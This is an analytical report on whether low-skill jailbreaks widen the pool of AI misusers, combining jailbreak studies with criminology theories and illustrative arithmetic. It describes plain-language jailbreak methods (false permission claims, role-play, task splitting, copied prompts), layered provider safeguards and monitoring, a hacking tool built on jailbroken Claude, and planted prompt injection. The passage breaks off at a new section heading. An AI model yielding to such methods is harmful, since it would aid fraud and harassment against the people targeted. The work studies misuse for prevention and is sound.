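# How low-skill jailbreaks change who misuses AI systems

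## What is a low-skill jailbreak, and what skill does it replace?

A jailbreak is an input that gets an AI model to do something its safeguards should make it refuse. The word comes from software security, where it means getting past the limits a manufacturer has put on a device. Some jailbreaks require programming and a lot of computing power. A low-skill jailbreak uses ordinary language, and a person can copy or improvise it without technical knowledge.

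Many offences, especially cybercrime, have required knowledge that most people lack. If anyone can talk a capable AI model into supplying it, misusers (people who use an AI system to do or attempt something harmful or forbidden by its provider) might become more numerous and less skilled, and their motives might change. The evidence conflicts on whether this has happened. Studies of underground forums, where people trade and discuss cybercrime online, find that novices gained little, while AI companies and security firms have documented unskilled people carrying out large attacks. A jailbreak replaces only part of what an offender needs to know, and how much it replaces depends on the offence and the model. Some of the disagreement probably comes from treating a jailbreak as if it replaced all of that knowledge.

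### How a model comes to refuse

A language model is a program that writes by predicting, piece by piece, what text should come next. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), an assessment by more than 100 independent experts, developers build one by first running billions or trillions of examples through a network of simple calculating units and adjusting the strength of the connections whenever the network makes a mistake. The resulting model has broad information and no particular tendency to withhold any of it. Developers can filter dangerous material out of the examples beforehand, but filtering at that scale is expensive and error-prone, so some usually remains.

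Refusal comes from a later stage of training. Developers show the model good answers, reward outputs that human raters approve of and penalise the others, until the model politely refuses requests such as writing a scam email. It learns this tendency from examples, so it can fail to refuse a harmful request that looks unlike them. In *Don't Listen To Me*, Yu, Liu and colleagues (2024) trace this weakness to a conflict between two aims of training, satisfying users and refusing some of their requests. In their account, a jailbreak pushes the model towards satisfying the user.

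Refusal training doesn't always work, so providers add other protections. Anthropic's *Building safeguards for Claude* (2025) describes one large developer's approach. Separate models called classifiers scan conversations as they happen for particular kinds of violation. When one flags a conversation, the system can add instructions that steer the answer or, in a narrow set of cases, stop it altogether. Staff also investigate patterns of violation across an account and can issue a warning or close it. Software summarises individual exchanges and analyses the summaries together to catch conduct that looks harmful only in the aggregate. "Safeguards" covers all of these measures, from refusal training and filters to monitoring and account bans. The layers matter for crime because one forbidden answer is a small part of a fraud that runs for weeks, and someone who gets past a refusal may lose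 their account within days.

Developers also collect successful jailbreaks and train their models against them. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* explains that developers need specific examples of a failure before they can train it away, so attackers keep finding new ones. In May 2026 the networking company Cisco published tests of 15 closed models from five developers. SiliconANGLE (2026) reported that single prompts succeeded between 2.2% and 64.9% of the time, depending on the model. When the attacker could continue the conversation, the range was 7.9% to 88.3%. Cisco's testers are professionals, so these are not figures for the general public, although continuing a conversation takes patience more than expertise.

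### Plain-language methods and technical ones

The most common plain-language methods are false claims of permission, role-play, task splitting and copied prompts. Someone falsely claiming permission might pose as a security tester, and Cisco's analysts found mostly this kind of claim in attackers' logs, according to IT Brew's *What’s the answer when LLMs aid cyber adversaries?*. In role-play, the person asks the model to answer as a character, or inside a story, to which the usual rules do not apply. Task splitting means breaking a forbidden job into pieces that each look innocent. A copied prompt is someone else's jailbreak pasted in unchanged, and the security company Bitsight found some from 2023 still circulating.

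Other methods need computing skill. An attacker can use a program to search for a string of characters, often gibberish, that makes the model comply. If the model is open-weight, meaning anyone can download its files and run and alter them outside the developer's control, an attacker can also retrain it to stop refusing. In *The Jailbreak Tax*, Nikolić, Sun and colleagues (2025) tested both methods among eight kinds of jailbreak, but left them out on their largest open model to save computing effort.

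The division between low-skill and high-skill jailbreaks is not firm, because one person can do the difficult part for many others. Mascellino (2026) reports in *Russian Hacker Turns Jailbroken Claude Into Pentest Platform* that a Russian-speaking actor, Trim, built a commercial hacking tool on jailbroken Claude models. Customers of such a tool would not have to find a jailbreak themselves.

### Four abilities

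Causing harm with a model that would normally refuse takes four abilities: finding a jailbreak that works, applying it to the request at hand, judging whether the output is any good, and turning the output into harm. For a fraudster, the last means reaching victims and getting the money out without being caught. A low-skill jailbreak replaces the skill needed to find and apply a jailbreak, but not the skill needed to judge the output or cause harm with it.

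Nikolić and colleagues wanted to know how good a jailbroken model's answers are. Grading dangerous answers takes an expert, so they used harmless school math problems instead. They took models that could solve these word problems and taught them to refuse, and one version refused more than 99% of them. Then they jailbroke the models and checked the answers against the known solutions.

A pupil might paste a jailbreak into a model that refuses to do homework and get an answer to a sum. Unless the pupil can already do the sum, they have no way to check the answer and are no better at explaining the working to a teacher.

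The number may well be wrong. Nikolić and colleagues define a "jailbreak tax", the share of a model's original accuracy that the jailbreak costs:

jailbreak tax = (accuracy before − accuracy when jailbroken) ÷ accuracy before

Accuracy after the jailbreak counts only the questions that the model answered. If a model got 90% right before and 45% right afterwards, the tax is 50%. The highest tax in the experiments was 92%, for methods in which a second AI model keeps rewriting the request. A method that fills the prompt with sample exchanges had a tax of almost zero. Both kinds got past the refusals, so a jailbreak's success rate is a poor guide to how useful the answers are.

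This effect is smaller in some newer models. *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities* (Zhu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) found that, when jailbroken, Anthropic's small Haiku 4.5 lost an average of 33.1% of its accuracy, while the far stronger Opus 4.6 lost only 7.7%. However, a preliminary trial on a longer task, using a version of Opus 4.6 trained without refusals, showed a loss of about 40%. A person who cannot judge the output therefore gets bad answers less often than before, at least on exam-style questions with one right answer, but still cannot tell which answers are bad.

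How much offender skill a jailbreak replaces depends on the model it unlocks. Offender skill is the knowledge and practical ability that a person brings to an offence, as distinct from tools and contacts. An agent, meaning an AI system that carries out a task over many steps by using software tools, can run the code it has written, read the error message and try again. Once unlocked, the model itself judges its output and does some of the work of turning it into action. The same jailbreak typed by the same novice may therefore replace very little skill when it unlocks a weak chatbot, and much more when it unlocks a strong agent. A jailbreak's success rate does not measure this difference. The useful measure is uplift, the difference between what a person achieves with AI help and what the same person would achieve without it.

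### What inexperienced people managed

Yu and colleagues tested whether people without expertise can produce their own jailbreaks. The test is now dated, because its target was GPT-3.5, an early model behind ChatGPT. The researchers recruited 92 people through social media and word of mouth. All had used ChatGPT before, and nearly two thirds were aged 18 to 25. Participants rated their own knowledge of jailbreaking from 1 to 10. The researchers classed the half who rated themselves 5 or below as novices and the other half as experts. They split each half into two groups of 23, one that could use ChatGPT to help design its prompts and one that had to work alone.

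Every participant tried to get the model to write a believable fake news story in as much detail as possible. The researchers explained what a jailbreak is but showed no examples. Participants could make as many or as few attempts as they liked. Human annotators then scored each response from 0 (a refusal) to 3 (a detailed answer).

Of the 46 novices, 39 began by simply asking for the story, and the model refused every time. Then 21 of them made small changes, such as telling the model to override its restrictions, and those failed too. Only 11 of the 46 experts tried the direct request, and most experts went on to imitate jailbreaks they already knew. The novices who kept going had to invent their own approaches, which were more varied than the experts'. Some claimed that the story would help protect people, a type of disguise the researchers had not seen in their collection of existing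 prompts. Every participant who tried it got at least one detailed response.

Yu and colleagues conclude that users often succeeded whatever their expertise, although their results were a little less even. Experts succeeded more times and reached the higher scores more often, while some novices got only refusals. Help from ChatGPT made no statistically significant difference, which may mean that people did not need it or that the groups were too small to show an effect. Participants also rated their own expertise, and few placed themselves at 8 or above.

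The choice of task limits the study more than any of this. Anyone who reads the news can tell whether a fake story is believable, and the story needs no further work once the model has written it. The experiment therefore tested whether people could find and apply a jailbreak, but barely tested whether they could judge output in a field they don't understand. It is good evidence that ordinary people could get past a 2023-era model's refusals, but it cannot show that they could have done anything difficult with the output.

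Creo, Castro Fernandez and Cebrian (2025) later studied conversations outside the laboratory in *Mass-Scale Analysis of In-the-Wild Conversations Reveals Complexity Bounds on LLM Jailbreaking*. They gathered more than 2.2 million conversations from general chatbot users and from hacking events where people tried to break models, and analysed a sample of about 104,000. They compared jailbreaks with normal chats on a dozen measures, including vocabulary, readability and how predictable the text was. They measured the differences with Cliff's delta, which runs from −1 to 1 and is 0 when a text from one group is equally likely to score higher or lower than a text from the other. The average was 0.016. Successful jailbreaks were somewhat longer than normal messages (0.20), but hardly any other difference stood out.

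This finding shows that people who get toxic text out of chatbots write in an ordinary way. It is weaker evidence that jailbreaks by people with a criminal purpose are simple, because of how the study defined a jailbreak. Creo and colleagues counted a conversation as a successful jailbreak when software rated both the user's words and the model's reply as toxic, whatever the user was after. An exchange of insults would qualify. A polite, well-disguised request for something dangerous would probably be counted as a normal conversation, even though most plain-language methods rely on disguise.

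A jailbreak prompt can also be easy to use even if its text isn't simple. Yu and colleagues collected 448 jailbreak prompts from forums and websites. The prompts averaged 293 words, and longer ones did slightly better (a correlation of about 0.2). Writing a careful prompt of that length takes some effort, but pasting it takes none, and the number of possible misusers depends on the effort of pasting.

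### Three cases that are easy to confuse

Writing about AI and crime tends to conflate three situations that involve different offenders. The question of who misuses AI is mainly about the situation where the would-be offender is the user and defeats the provider's safeguards on their own account, as in everything described so far.

Jailbreaking a chatbot one is using differs from manipulating an AI system that belongs to someone else. Cisco Talos, Cisco's threat-intelligence team, gives the example of an attacker who plants instructions in a database that a company's model consults, so that the model follows them when a user asks a question. Here the user is a victim, and getting the text in front of the target system can require other skills. Security writers call this prompt injection, but Talos also classes jailbreaks as a form of prompt injection, so the term does not distinguish the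 two. Figures on such attacks describe how secure companies' AI systems are, and should not be included in any count of people who jailbreak the chatbots they use.

Some misuse needs no jailbreak. Talos compared the features that sellers advertise for criminal AI models with Anthropic's figures on what ordinary people do with Claude, and found mostly the same tasks: programming, writing and research. A fraudster who wants a letter translated or a web page tidied can usually just ask. Those who want more can download an open-weight model whose refusals someone has already removed. No provider monitors how they use it, though the better models need powerful hardware. Buying a model from other criminals is riskier. When Talos tried to get access to one called FraudGPT, the seller supplied a login that did not work and then asked for cryptocurrency to fix it.

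This last kind of misuse is the baseline for judging what a jailbreak adds. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* puts the best open-weight models less than a year behind the best closed ones. If a novice could have got much the same help from an open-weight model, or by asking a mainstream chatbot openly, the jailbreak added little, however serious the crime. An unskilled person's use of AI in an attack is evidence about jailbreaks only if the safeguards would have stopped the plain request and the person had no equally good alternative within reach.

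## What does criminology predict when an offence becomes easier?

A jailbreak that gives someone real uplift makes some offence easier for that person. Criminologists have studied changes like this for decades, usually for burglary or car theft, and six of their theories bear on AI misuse. The theories differ mainly over how many people would offend if they knew how, though none implies that everyone would.

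### Opportunity as a cause of crime

Lawrence Cohen and Marcus Felson's *Social Change and Crime Rate Trends* (1979) looked for the causes of crime in the situation, whereas criminologists had looked for them in the offender for most of the twentieth century. Under their routine activity theory, a predatory crime requires a motivated offender and a suitable target to meet in the absence of a capable guardian, meaning anyone or anything whose presence would prevent the offence. Crime can therefore rise while the number of people who want to offend stays the same. Cohen and Felson attributed the rise in American crime after the Second World War to people spending more time away from home, which left houses empty, and owning more portable goods worth stealing.

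In routine activity theory's terms, the person misusing an AI system is the offender and the person harmed is the target. The provider's safeguards are one guardian among several, since a fraudster also has to get past the victim's suspicion and the bank's checks on unusual payments. A jailbreak removes only the provider's safeguards. The theory therefore implies more attempts, but how many succeed depends on the remaining guardians.

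In *Opportunity makes the thief. Really?*, Clarke (2012) looks back on work that began at the British Home Office in the early 1970s and recalls critics who did not accept that opportunity causes crime. They assumed that it determines only when and where a crime takes place. If they were right, an easier method would change how determined people offend, but not how many people offend.

The rational choice approach gives a reason to think the number would change too. Clarke and Cornish (1985), in *Modeling Offenders' Decisions*, proposed treating crime as the outcome of broadly rational decisions instead of a fixed disposition. "Broadly" allows for people who decide quickly and on poor information. A crude version of the reasoning is that someone will attempt an offence when

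chance of success × gain > effort + chance of getting caught × penalty

A low-skill jailbreak mainly reduces the effort misuse takes. Someone who would spend an evening, but no more, on humiliating a former colleague won't learn a method that takes a month, but may well try one that takes an hour, without any change in their character. People with a lot to gain were already willing to put in the month, so the newcomers should mostly be people with little to gain.

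Clarke and Cornish argued that a model of this kind has to be specific to one form of crime, because the effort and rewards of burglary differ greatly from those of fraud. It also has to separate a person's involvement in crime from the decisions around a particular offence. In their example of residential burglary, they treat getting involved, committing the burglary, continuing and giving up as separate decisions. Someone who jailbreaks a chatbot once to see whether it works has made one of these decisions and may never face the others.

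### Resources and crime scripts

Ekblom and Tilley (2000) argued in *Going equipped* that offenders can exploit a potential opportunity only if they have the resources for it. For example, a car with the keys in it is an opportunity only for someone who can drive, and a thief who wants to sell it must also be able to find a buyer. Resources include tools, knowledge and accomplices, so the term is broader than offender skill. To explain patterns of crime, criminologists therefore have to know who has these resources and how social and technical change redistributes them.

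If a jailbroken model gives everyone the same resource, the resources that are still scarce determine who benefits. A fraudster who can move stolen money but writes poor English gains a great deal. Someone who writes equally poor English and has no way to move stolen money gains little, because the model improves their letters but they still can't move the money.

In *The Procedural Analysis of Offending and Its Relevance for Situational Prevention* (1994), Clarke's co-author Cornish set out a method for listing what an offence requires. He borrowed the idea of a script from cognitive scientists, who had used it to describe how people know to enter a restaurant, wait for a table, order, eat, pay and leave. A crime script is the sequence of steps that an offence requires, from preparation to profit and escape. Each step needs its own people, equipment and location.

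One of Cornish's examples is "ringing", in which thieves steal a car, hide it, disguise it, market it and sell it. If they know two ways of doing each of these five scenes, they have 2⁵ = 32 possible routes through the crime, though only some will work in practice. A third way of doing one scene raises the total to 3 × 2⁴ = 48. But thieves who have no way of doing one scene have 0 × 2⁴ = 0 routes, however good they are at the other four.

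An offender has to complete every step of a crime, so the effect of a jailbreak depends on which steps they can already manage. It gives a practised offender a few more ways to commit the crime. It makes the crime possible for someone who lacked only the step it supplies, but makes no difference to someone who lacks a second step as well. A romance scammer, for example, has to create a believable profile, find victims, win their trust over weeks, ask for money, and receive it in a way that the police cannot easily trace. A chatbot that writes affectionate messages helps the scammer win trust but does little to help them collect the money.

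Cornish also drew on psychological research that distinguishes knowing facts from knowing how to do something, with practice turning the first into the second. Beginners tend to have thin scripts, while experienced offenders have alternatives ready for when something goes wrong. Things often go wrong because other people are trying to prevent the crime. A chatbot can pass on any amount of information, but it can't give the user practice. An agent changes this somewhat because it can carry out scenes itself if they take place on a computer.

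When a scene in an offence becomes easier, who works with whom may also change. Cornish compares finding people for an offence to casting a play: when qualified people are scarce, organisers may take whoever is available, and experienced offenders teach newcomers their parts. A fraud gang that once needed fluent writers could give the job to someone who barely speaks the victims' language. Some newcomers might join existing groups as junior members, so a search for lone novices would miss them.

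### Learning crime from other people

The theories so far largely take the wish to offend for granted, but social learning theory tries to explain it. The American criminologist Ronald Akers combined behavioural psychology with Edwin Sutherland's older theory of differential association, which holds that people learn crime from those they associate with. According to EBSCO's *Ronald L. Akers (criminologist)*, an early version that Akers developed with Robert Burgess held that people learn crime through social interaction and through the rewards it brings compared with conforming. In this theory, people are more likely to offend if they associate with offenders, pick up attitudes that approve of offending, and expect more reward than punishment. They also copy what they see others do.

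On this account, a jailbreak supplies technique and little else, without friends who approve or a reason to think crime is worthwhile. People who lack those things would mostly not use it, and people who have them could often have learnt a technique from the same friends. Hughes, Collier and Thomas (2026) apply the argument to hacking communities in *Stand-Alone Complex or Vibercrime*. They say new members value the social connections and shared identity as much as the knowledge. An AI instructor would replace only part of what those members came for.

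Dupont, Whelan and Paquette (2026), in *What hackers talk about when they talk about AI*, argue that social learning theory is incomplete for cybercrime. They think it works well enough for street crime and drug use, where methods change slowly. But cybercriminals and defenders keep changing their methods in response to each other, and a theory about whether people conform or deviate explains little about how a new method spreads. To fill this gap, they use the diffusion of innovations, a theory that the American sociologist Everett Rogers developed from the early 1960s to explain how new ideas and practices spread through a community.

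In Rogers's account, a person hears about an innovation, forms an opinion of it, decides after a trial whether to adopt it, puts it to use, and then either keeps it or gives it up. Five perceived qualities affect how quickly people adopt:

- its advantage over what they already use
- its fit with their needs and values
- its complexity
- how easily they can try it out
- how visible its results are to others

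A low-skill jailbreak is simple and easy to try, since a person can paste one into a free chatbot in a minute. Its advantage over the alternatives is less certain. Many people will therefore probably try jailbreaks, and a good number will probably give up.

Criminals also face obstacles that Rogers's farmers and doctors did not. Dupont and colleagues propose the term "change retardants" for whatever discourages offenders from adopting something new. Examples include contradictory information, rumours that discredit the experts, fear of arrest, and publicity about other people's failures. However, adoption speeds up when users alter an innovation to suit themselves, which Rogers called re-invention. With AI, people who are already skilled would do much of this re-invention.

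### Many newcomers or few?

When an offence becomes easier, opportunity theories predict many new offenders, while social learning theory predicts few. The disagreement is largely about whether people were held back by not knowing how. If many people already wanted to defraud or harass someone and lacked only the means, a low-skill jailbreak lets them do it. But if people usually get the motive from the same people who teach them the method, hardly anyone has the motive without the means, so the jailbreak adds few offenders.

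The spread of illegal music downloading suggests that the theories are less opposed than they look. Dupont and colleagues describe a study by Panas and Ninni of university students, in which personal communication had influenced 80% of those who took up downloading. So even an offence that needed almost no skill spread through contacts, as Akers would expect. It also became extremely common, because those contacts were ordinary friends who saw little wrong with it. Social learning theory therefore implies few newcomers only where people who approve of the offence are rare. They are probably rare for a break-in at a hospital's network, but may not be for a fake image of a classmate that teenagers treat as a joke.

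Clarke and Cornish's distinction between committing a single offence and continuing to offend narrows the gap further. Opportunity might largely determine how many people try something once, while contacts might largely determine how many continue and learn to make money from it. Many people would then try it briefly, and a small group would continue. A survey of chatbot users and a study of regulars on an underground forum could therefore reach opposite conclusions about newcomers, and each could be correct for the people it covered.

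Timing also complicates the comparison. Rogers divided adopters by how early they take up an innovation. The first 2.5% are innovators, who don't mind uncertainty, and the next 13.5% are respected members of the community whom others watch. An early majority and a late majority follow, each 34%, and the final 16% resist change longest. If offenders take up AI in this order, the earliest misusers should be unusually capable, and average skill should fall only once the majority joins. Dupont and colleagues judged that cybercriminals were still experimenting in the first half of 2025, so evidence from the early years could understate the eventual number of novices. This defence of the opportunity theories gets weaker the longer an easy method circulates without attracting novices.

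An influx of newcomers drawn by an easier method does not guarantee lasting growth either. Hughes and colleagues use a model by Anderson and colleagues in which a new kind of cybercrime passes through six stages, only one of which is getting over the barriers to entry. Would-be offenders also have to find a way to scale up, get through bottlenecks and cope with defenders, and eventually they compete with each other for the same resources. If thousands of beginners send similar messages to the same potential victims, the victims grow wary and each beginner earns less, so some beginners may leave.

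### Do theories of street crime apply online?

Routine activity theory was about people and objects in physical places. A burglar has to be at the house when its owner is out. An online fraudster may be on another continent, and the message can sit in an inbox for a week before anyone reads it. Online crime also has no obvious equivalent of an unguarded place. If the theory depends on offender and target meeting in space and time, it seems to offer little help with online crime.

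The objection is right about the details, but most of the mechanisms still apply online. An inbox or a dating app connects an offender with a target much as a street does, and someone may or may not be watching over it. Effort still discourages people, and resources still limit them. Cornish considered a related objection, that a local analysis misses crimes that extend over wide areas and long periods, and replied that how local a crime is depends on what it requires. Cornish's own examples also went beyond street crime. In one, some offenders in the 1980s moved from tricking the telephone system into giving them free calls to breaking into computer networks, where they could use the skills they already had.

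The rough link between the number of offences and the number of offenders does not carry over to automated crime. A burglar can only be in one house at a time, so a tenfold rise in burglary would suggest many more burglars. But one person with an automated tool can contact thousands of potential victims in a day, so a surge in online fraud could come from a crowd of novices or from a few experienced people with better software. Researchers cannot tell which from crime totals alone, so any test of who misuses AI needs evidence about the people involved.

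### Five predictions

Together the theories yield five predictions about what happens when low-skill jailbreaks become available. Each of them could turn out to be wrong.

1. More people attempt misuse, and their average skill falls. Less effort attracts people for whom the offence used to be too much trouble, and they will mostly have less skill than those who managed without help. The prediction concerns attempts, since a newcomer may still fail at a later scene of the script. It would be wrong if the number of people attempting an offence stayed level after an easy method became widely available, or if known offenders accounted for the whole increase. Newcomers as skilled as their predecessors would count against it too. Arrest records are a poor test, because unskilled offenders probably get caught more often and would look numerous even if nothing had changed.

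2. Motives spread towards curiosity, spite and small gains. This follows from the inequality above: when effort falls, weaker reasons become sufficient. Cornish's account of joyriding shows how reasons can multiply around one technique. Young people who had learnt to steal fast cars began to put on driving displays for invited audiences, provoke police chases for the competition, and ram police vehicles in revenge. The prediction fails if newcomers want money as often as earlier offenders did, and in similar amounts. It would also fail, less obviously, if curious people jailbroke a model, enjoyed having done it and stopped there. Motives would then have spread among people who jailbreak, but not among those who cause harm.

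3. Skilled people gain as much as novices or more, and some become suppliers. Suppose a novice can complete one unit of criminal work in a day and an expert ten. A tool that doubles what each can do gives the novice one extra unit and the expert ten. A tool that does the whole job, and brings anyone up to twelve, gives the novice eleven and the expert two. Cornish's point about practice suggests that a chatbot is more like the doubling tool, while a strong agent may be closer to the other, so this prediction could hold for one generation of AI and fail for the next. Evidence that novices consistently get more uplift than experts on the same task would count against it. The part about suppliers rests on a simple incentive, since someone who has found a working method can sell it many times over at little extra cost. It would be wrong if skilled people kept their methods to themselves, or if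 the sellers were mostly novices passing on what they had copied.

4. Growth is greatest where language was the main obstacle. A chatbot's most dependable product is fluent text, and in a scam by message fluent text is a large part of the script. Hughes and colleagues note that shared language heavily structures cybercrime markets and that better translation could make them more international. A fairly sharp test follows. Scams in languages that few foreign fraudsters speak should grow faster than scams in English, and offences that depend on physical access or special equipment should grow least. Equal growth across all of these would count against the prediction, and so would faster growth in technical offences such as breaking into networks. Even a clear success would say more about AI than about jailbreaks, because ordinary translation doesn't need one.

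5. People whose misuse a provider blocks move elsewhere only in part. Criminologists call such a move displacement: a shift of offending to another place, time, target, method, offence or person after one route closes. Cornish and Clarke (1987), in *Understanding Crime Displacement*, analysed it through "choice-structuring properties", the particular mix of payoffs, risks and required skills that makes an offence suit some people and not others. Hesseling's review, *Displacement*, reports that offenders are most likely to switch when the alternative is familiar or shares these properties. Someone who used a jailbreak because it was easy may therefore not bother with a method that needs a powerful computer, while a skilled person has other scripts ready. Blocking should discourage the least skilled most. The rival view, which Barnes traces to "hydraulic" theories of crime, is that offenders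 are almost compelled to offend and nearly always find another outlet. A return of total misuse to its old level soon after a block would favour that view, and no movement at all would contradict the prediction from the other side. Complete displacement would be less telling if another jailbreak, just as easy, was one search away, since rational choice theory also implies that people will switch when the alternative costs them almost nothing.

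## How much could the number and mix of misusers change?

The predictions that more people will attempt misuse, and for more varied reasons, don't specify the size of either change. The examples below use simple arithmetic to show what the size depends on. Their numbers are invented, so the results are not forecasts, but the examples show how much the results change when one assumption changes.

In this model, a person attempts an offence if they are able to, and if

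expected gain > effort + risk + moral cost

This is the rational choice inequality, with the threat of punishment shortened to "risk" and moral cost added. The payoff may be money, revenge or amusement, and the chance of success is the person's own estimate. Moral cost is how much committing the offence would bother the person. This term allows for social learning, since friends who approve of fraud lower its moral cost.

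The reasoning goes back to the economist Gary Becker's essay *Crime and Punishment* (1974), first published in 1968. The economists MacLeod and Rivera describe Becker as treating crime like a market, in which people weigh benefits against costs. They also find that how much people respond to deterrence varies considerably with context, which is a good reason not to apply numbers from one offence to another.

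### A lower skill threshold

Suppose offenders' skill follows a normal distribution (a bell curve), in which about two thirds of offenders are within one standard deviation of the average. If an offence requires skill three standard deviations above the average, around 1,350 offenders per million are skilled enough to commit it. If a jailbreak lowers the requirement to two standard deviations, the number rises to 22,750, almost 17 times as many.

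The increase is so large because the bell curve is very thin at its far end. Lowering the skill threshold from four standard deviations above the mean to three would multiply the number of people able to commit an offence by 43, while lowering it from two to one would multiply it by only 7. Proportional growth could therefore be greatest in the offences that the fewest people can commit now. But this assumes that a jailbreak lowers every threshold by the same amount, and the hardest offences often also require equipment or accomplices.

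Most people who are able to offend don't want to. If one person in 1,000 is motivated at every skill level, the number who are both able and motivated rises from 1.35 to 22.75 per million. But skill and motive may be related. In his January 2026 essay *The Adolescence of Technology*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argues that they may be negatively correlated for mass killing. Someone able to release a plague probably has a doctorate, a promising career and a lot to lose, while a disturbed loner who wants to kill people usually lacks the discipline and training. A capable enough AI model would give the loner the ability without the career that used to come with it.

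Conversely, it is plausible that most people who badly want to break into computers already can, because they may have spent years learning how. The table varies the share of motivated people among those who were already able, and keeps it at 1 in 1,000 among the 21,400 per million who become able.

| Relation between skill and motive | Motivated share of those already able | Able and motivated before, per million | After, per million | Increase |
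|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 in 1,000 | 1.35 | 22.75 | 17 times |
| Skilled people are less motivated | 1 in 10,000 | 0.135 | 21.5 | 160 times |
| Skilled people are more motivated | 1 in 100 | 13.5 | 34.9 | 2.6 times |

The number of newcomers is the same in every row, about 21 per million. The increase looks enormous in the second row only because there were hardly any misusers to begin with. If instead the most motivated people had already learnt the skill, and only 1 in 10,000 of the newly able wanted to use it, the same fall in the threshold would add about 2 newcomers per million to the existing 13.5, a rise of 16%.

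Amodei's essay also contains a good objection to this way of counting. Bad actors may not do what has become possible, and a process that takes months may demand more patience than most disturbed people have. Such people would have the ability to misuse the system but would not be willing to make the effort. Amodei thinks this is weak protection against catastrophic harm, since one sufficiently motivated person is enough to cause it. That seems right for a plague, but it is no reason to expect many new fraudsters.

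### A lower cost of trying

The second example concerns only people who are able to commit an offence and would get something out of it. Suppose their expected gains follow an exponential distribution with a mean of 50, in whatever units they value. Many people would then gain a little and a few would gain a lot. If effort, risk and moral cost add up to c, the share who try is

share who try = e^(−c/50)

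At a cost of 100, this is e^(−2), or 13.5%. If the cost falls to 10, it is e^(−0.2), or 81.9%. The average gain of those who try falls from 150 to 60, because in an exponential distribution it equals the cost plus the mean.

In this example, the people who were willing to pay 100 still expect to gain 150 on average. But five out of every six misusers are now people who expect to gain between 10 and 100, with an average of about 42. A researcher who interviewed all the misusers before and after the change would find much weaker motives on average the second time, although no individual's motive had weakened.

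Whether the mix of motives also changes depends on what the small gains are. If they are mostly curiosity, spite or a little money, the mix shifts towards those motives. This is plausible, but it doesn't follow from the arithmetic, because revenge on one particular person can be worth a great deal to someone.

The fall from 100 to 10 also requires effort to make up nearly all of the original total. If effort made up 45 of the 100, and risk and moral reluctance the other 55, a jailbreak that cut effort to 5 would lower the total only to 60. About 30% would then try, rather than 82%. An easier method does little to attract people who were deterred mainly by conscience or fear of prison.

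### One easier step, or all of them

So far the model counts people who try, whether or not they succeed. Suppose the crime script has five steps, and a novice has a 0.2 probability of completing each one. The chance of completing all five is 0.2⁵ = 0.00032, or about 1 in 3,100. If a chatbot raises the probability for one step to 0.9, the overall chance becomes 0.2⁴ × 0.9 = 0.00144, or about 1 in 700, which is 4.5 times as high but still means the novice nearly always fails.

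An expert who gets through each of five steps with a probability of 0.9 completes the offence 59% of the time. Raising one of those probabilities to 0.99 lifts this to 65%. The expert's proportional gain is much smaller than the novice's, but it adds 59 successes per 1,000 attempts, compared with one for the novice. Who gains more from AI can therefore depend on whether one compares ratios or numbers of extra crimes.

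An agent could raise the novice's chance of success at every step. If it raises all five chances to 0.5, the novice succeeds about 3% of the time. If it raises them all to 0.9, the novice succeeds as often as the expert did. But if the agent handles four steps at 0.9 and the novice still has to get the money out alone, at 0.2, the overall success rate is 13%. Even if the agent did its four steps perfectly, that rate could not exceed 20%.

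Phishing, in which criminals send deceptive messages to steal passwords or money, may have had a limiting step of this kind. In *LLM Cyber Evaluations Don't Capture Real-World Risk*, Lukošiūtė and Swanda (2025) looked for a surge in phishing after ChatGPT's release in November 2022. The FBI's complaint centre recorded no notable increase in reported phishing in 2023. Figures from the Anti-Phishing Working Group, an industry group, rose gradually until March 2023 and then dropped suddenly, which the group attributed to the closure of a service that gave away domain names. Lukošiūtė and Swanda infer that writing the emails was probably not the limiting step. They accept that slow adoption could also explain the figures. The data are also too early to show the effect of later models.

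Multiplying the probabilities assumes that the steps are independent, which is a simplification. Someone who doesn't understand what they are doing will tend to fail at several steps for the same reason. Repeated attempts may not be independent either. A person with a 1 in 700 chance of success per attempt has a 76% chance of succeeding at least once in 1,000 independent attempts, but the extra attempts don't help if they all fail for the same reason.

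The chance of success also affects who tries. If an attempt costs 10 units and succeeds with a probability of 0.00144, the payoff has to exceed about 6,900 units to justify it. Newcomers who judge their chances accurately would mostly stay out, so a wave of novice attempts would come largely from people who overestimate their chances. Many of them would probably give up once they learned how low those chances are.

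### Attempts, successes and harm

Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, applied the same kind of reasoning to nine types of cyberattack, from phishing by amateurs to espionage by states. Leaving their notation aside, their estimate of yearly harm is

harm = number of actors × attempts per actor × chance of success × damage per success

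An attack succeeds only if every step succeeds, as in the five-step example. Volume uplift is the ratio of the number of attempts with AI to the number without it, and efficacy uplift is the ratio of the chance of success with AI to the chance without it.

Attempts, successes and harm can grow at very different rates. Suppose 1,000 existing offenders each make ten attempts a year, succeed one time in ten and take $50,000 per success. Then 16,000 newcomers arrive, roughly the same 17-fold rise as in the first example. They also make ten attempts each a year, but they target smaller victims and take $5,000 per success.

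| Group | Attempts a year | Successes | Losses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Existing offenders | 10,000 | 1,000 | $50 million |
| Newcomers with one easier step | 160,000 | 230 | $1.2 million |
| Newcomers whose agent handles four steps | 160,000 | 21,000 | $105 million |

When only one step becomes easier, the newcomers multiply attempts by 17 but raise successes by only 23% and losses by about 2%. A company that counts blocked requests would see a large increase that a bank counting losses would barely notice. With the agent, the same newcomers triple total losses. The number of attempts is therefore a poor guide to harm, and a finding that novices did little damage with chatbots may not hold for agents.

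Murray and colleagues estimated that the AI of late 2025 increased expected harm in seven of the nine scenarios, most of all in amateur phishing, but they found no consistent pattern of AI helping weaker attackers more than stronger ones. In ransomware, where attackers lock a victim's files and demand payment, the estimated number of attackers targeting small companies rose, while the number targeting large ones hardly rose at all. These results are structured guesses, made by nine human experts for one scenario and by a language model playing the part of five different experts for the other eight. Murray and colleagues advise against using the exact figures for decisions.

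Their most important choice for the study of jailbreaks was to assume that attackers have full use of the AI's dangerous abilities, because even the best models can still be jailbroken. They note that one could multiply by the probability that an attacker gets past the safeguards. That probability presumably differs from person to person. If a low-skill jailbreak raises it from 0.1 to 0.9 for a novice and from 0.9 to 0.95 for an expert, who already had other ways in, the novice's chance of access grows ninefold and the expert's hardly changes. A calculation that assumes everyone already has access leaves out this difference.

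### From an attempt to a business

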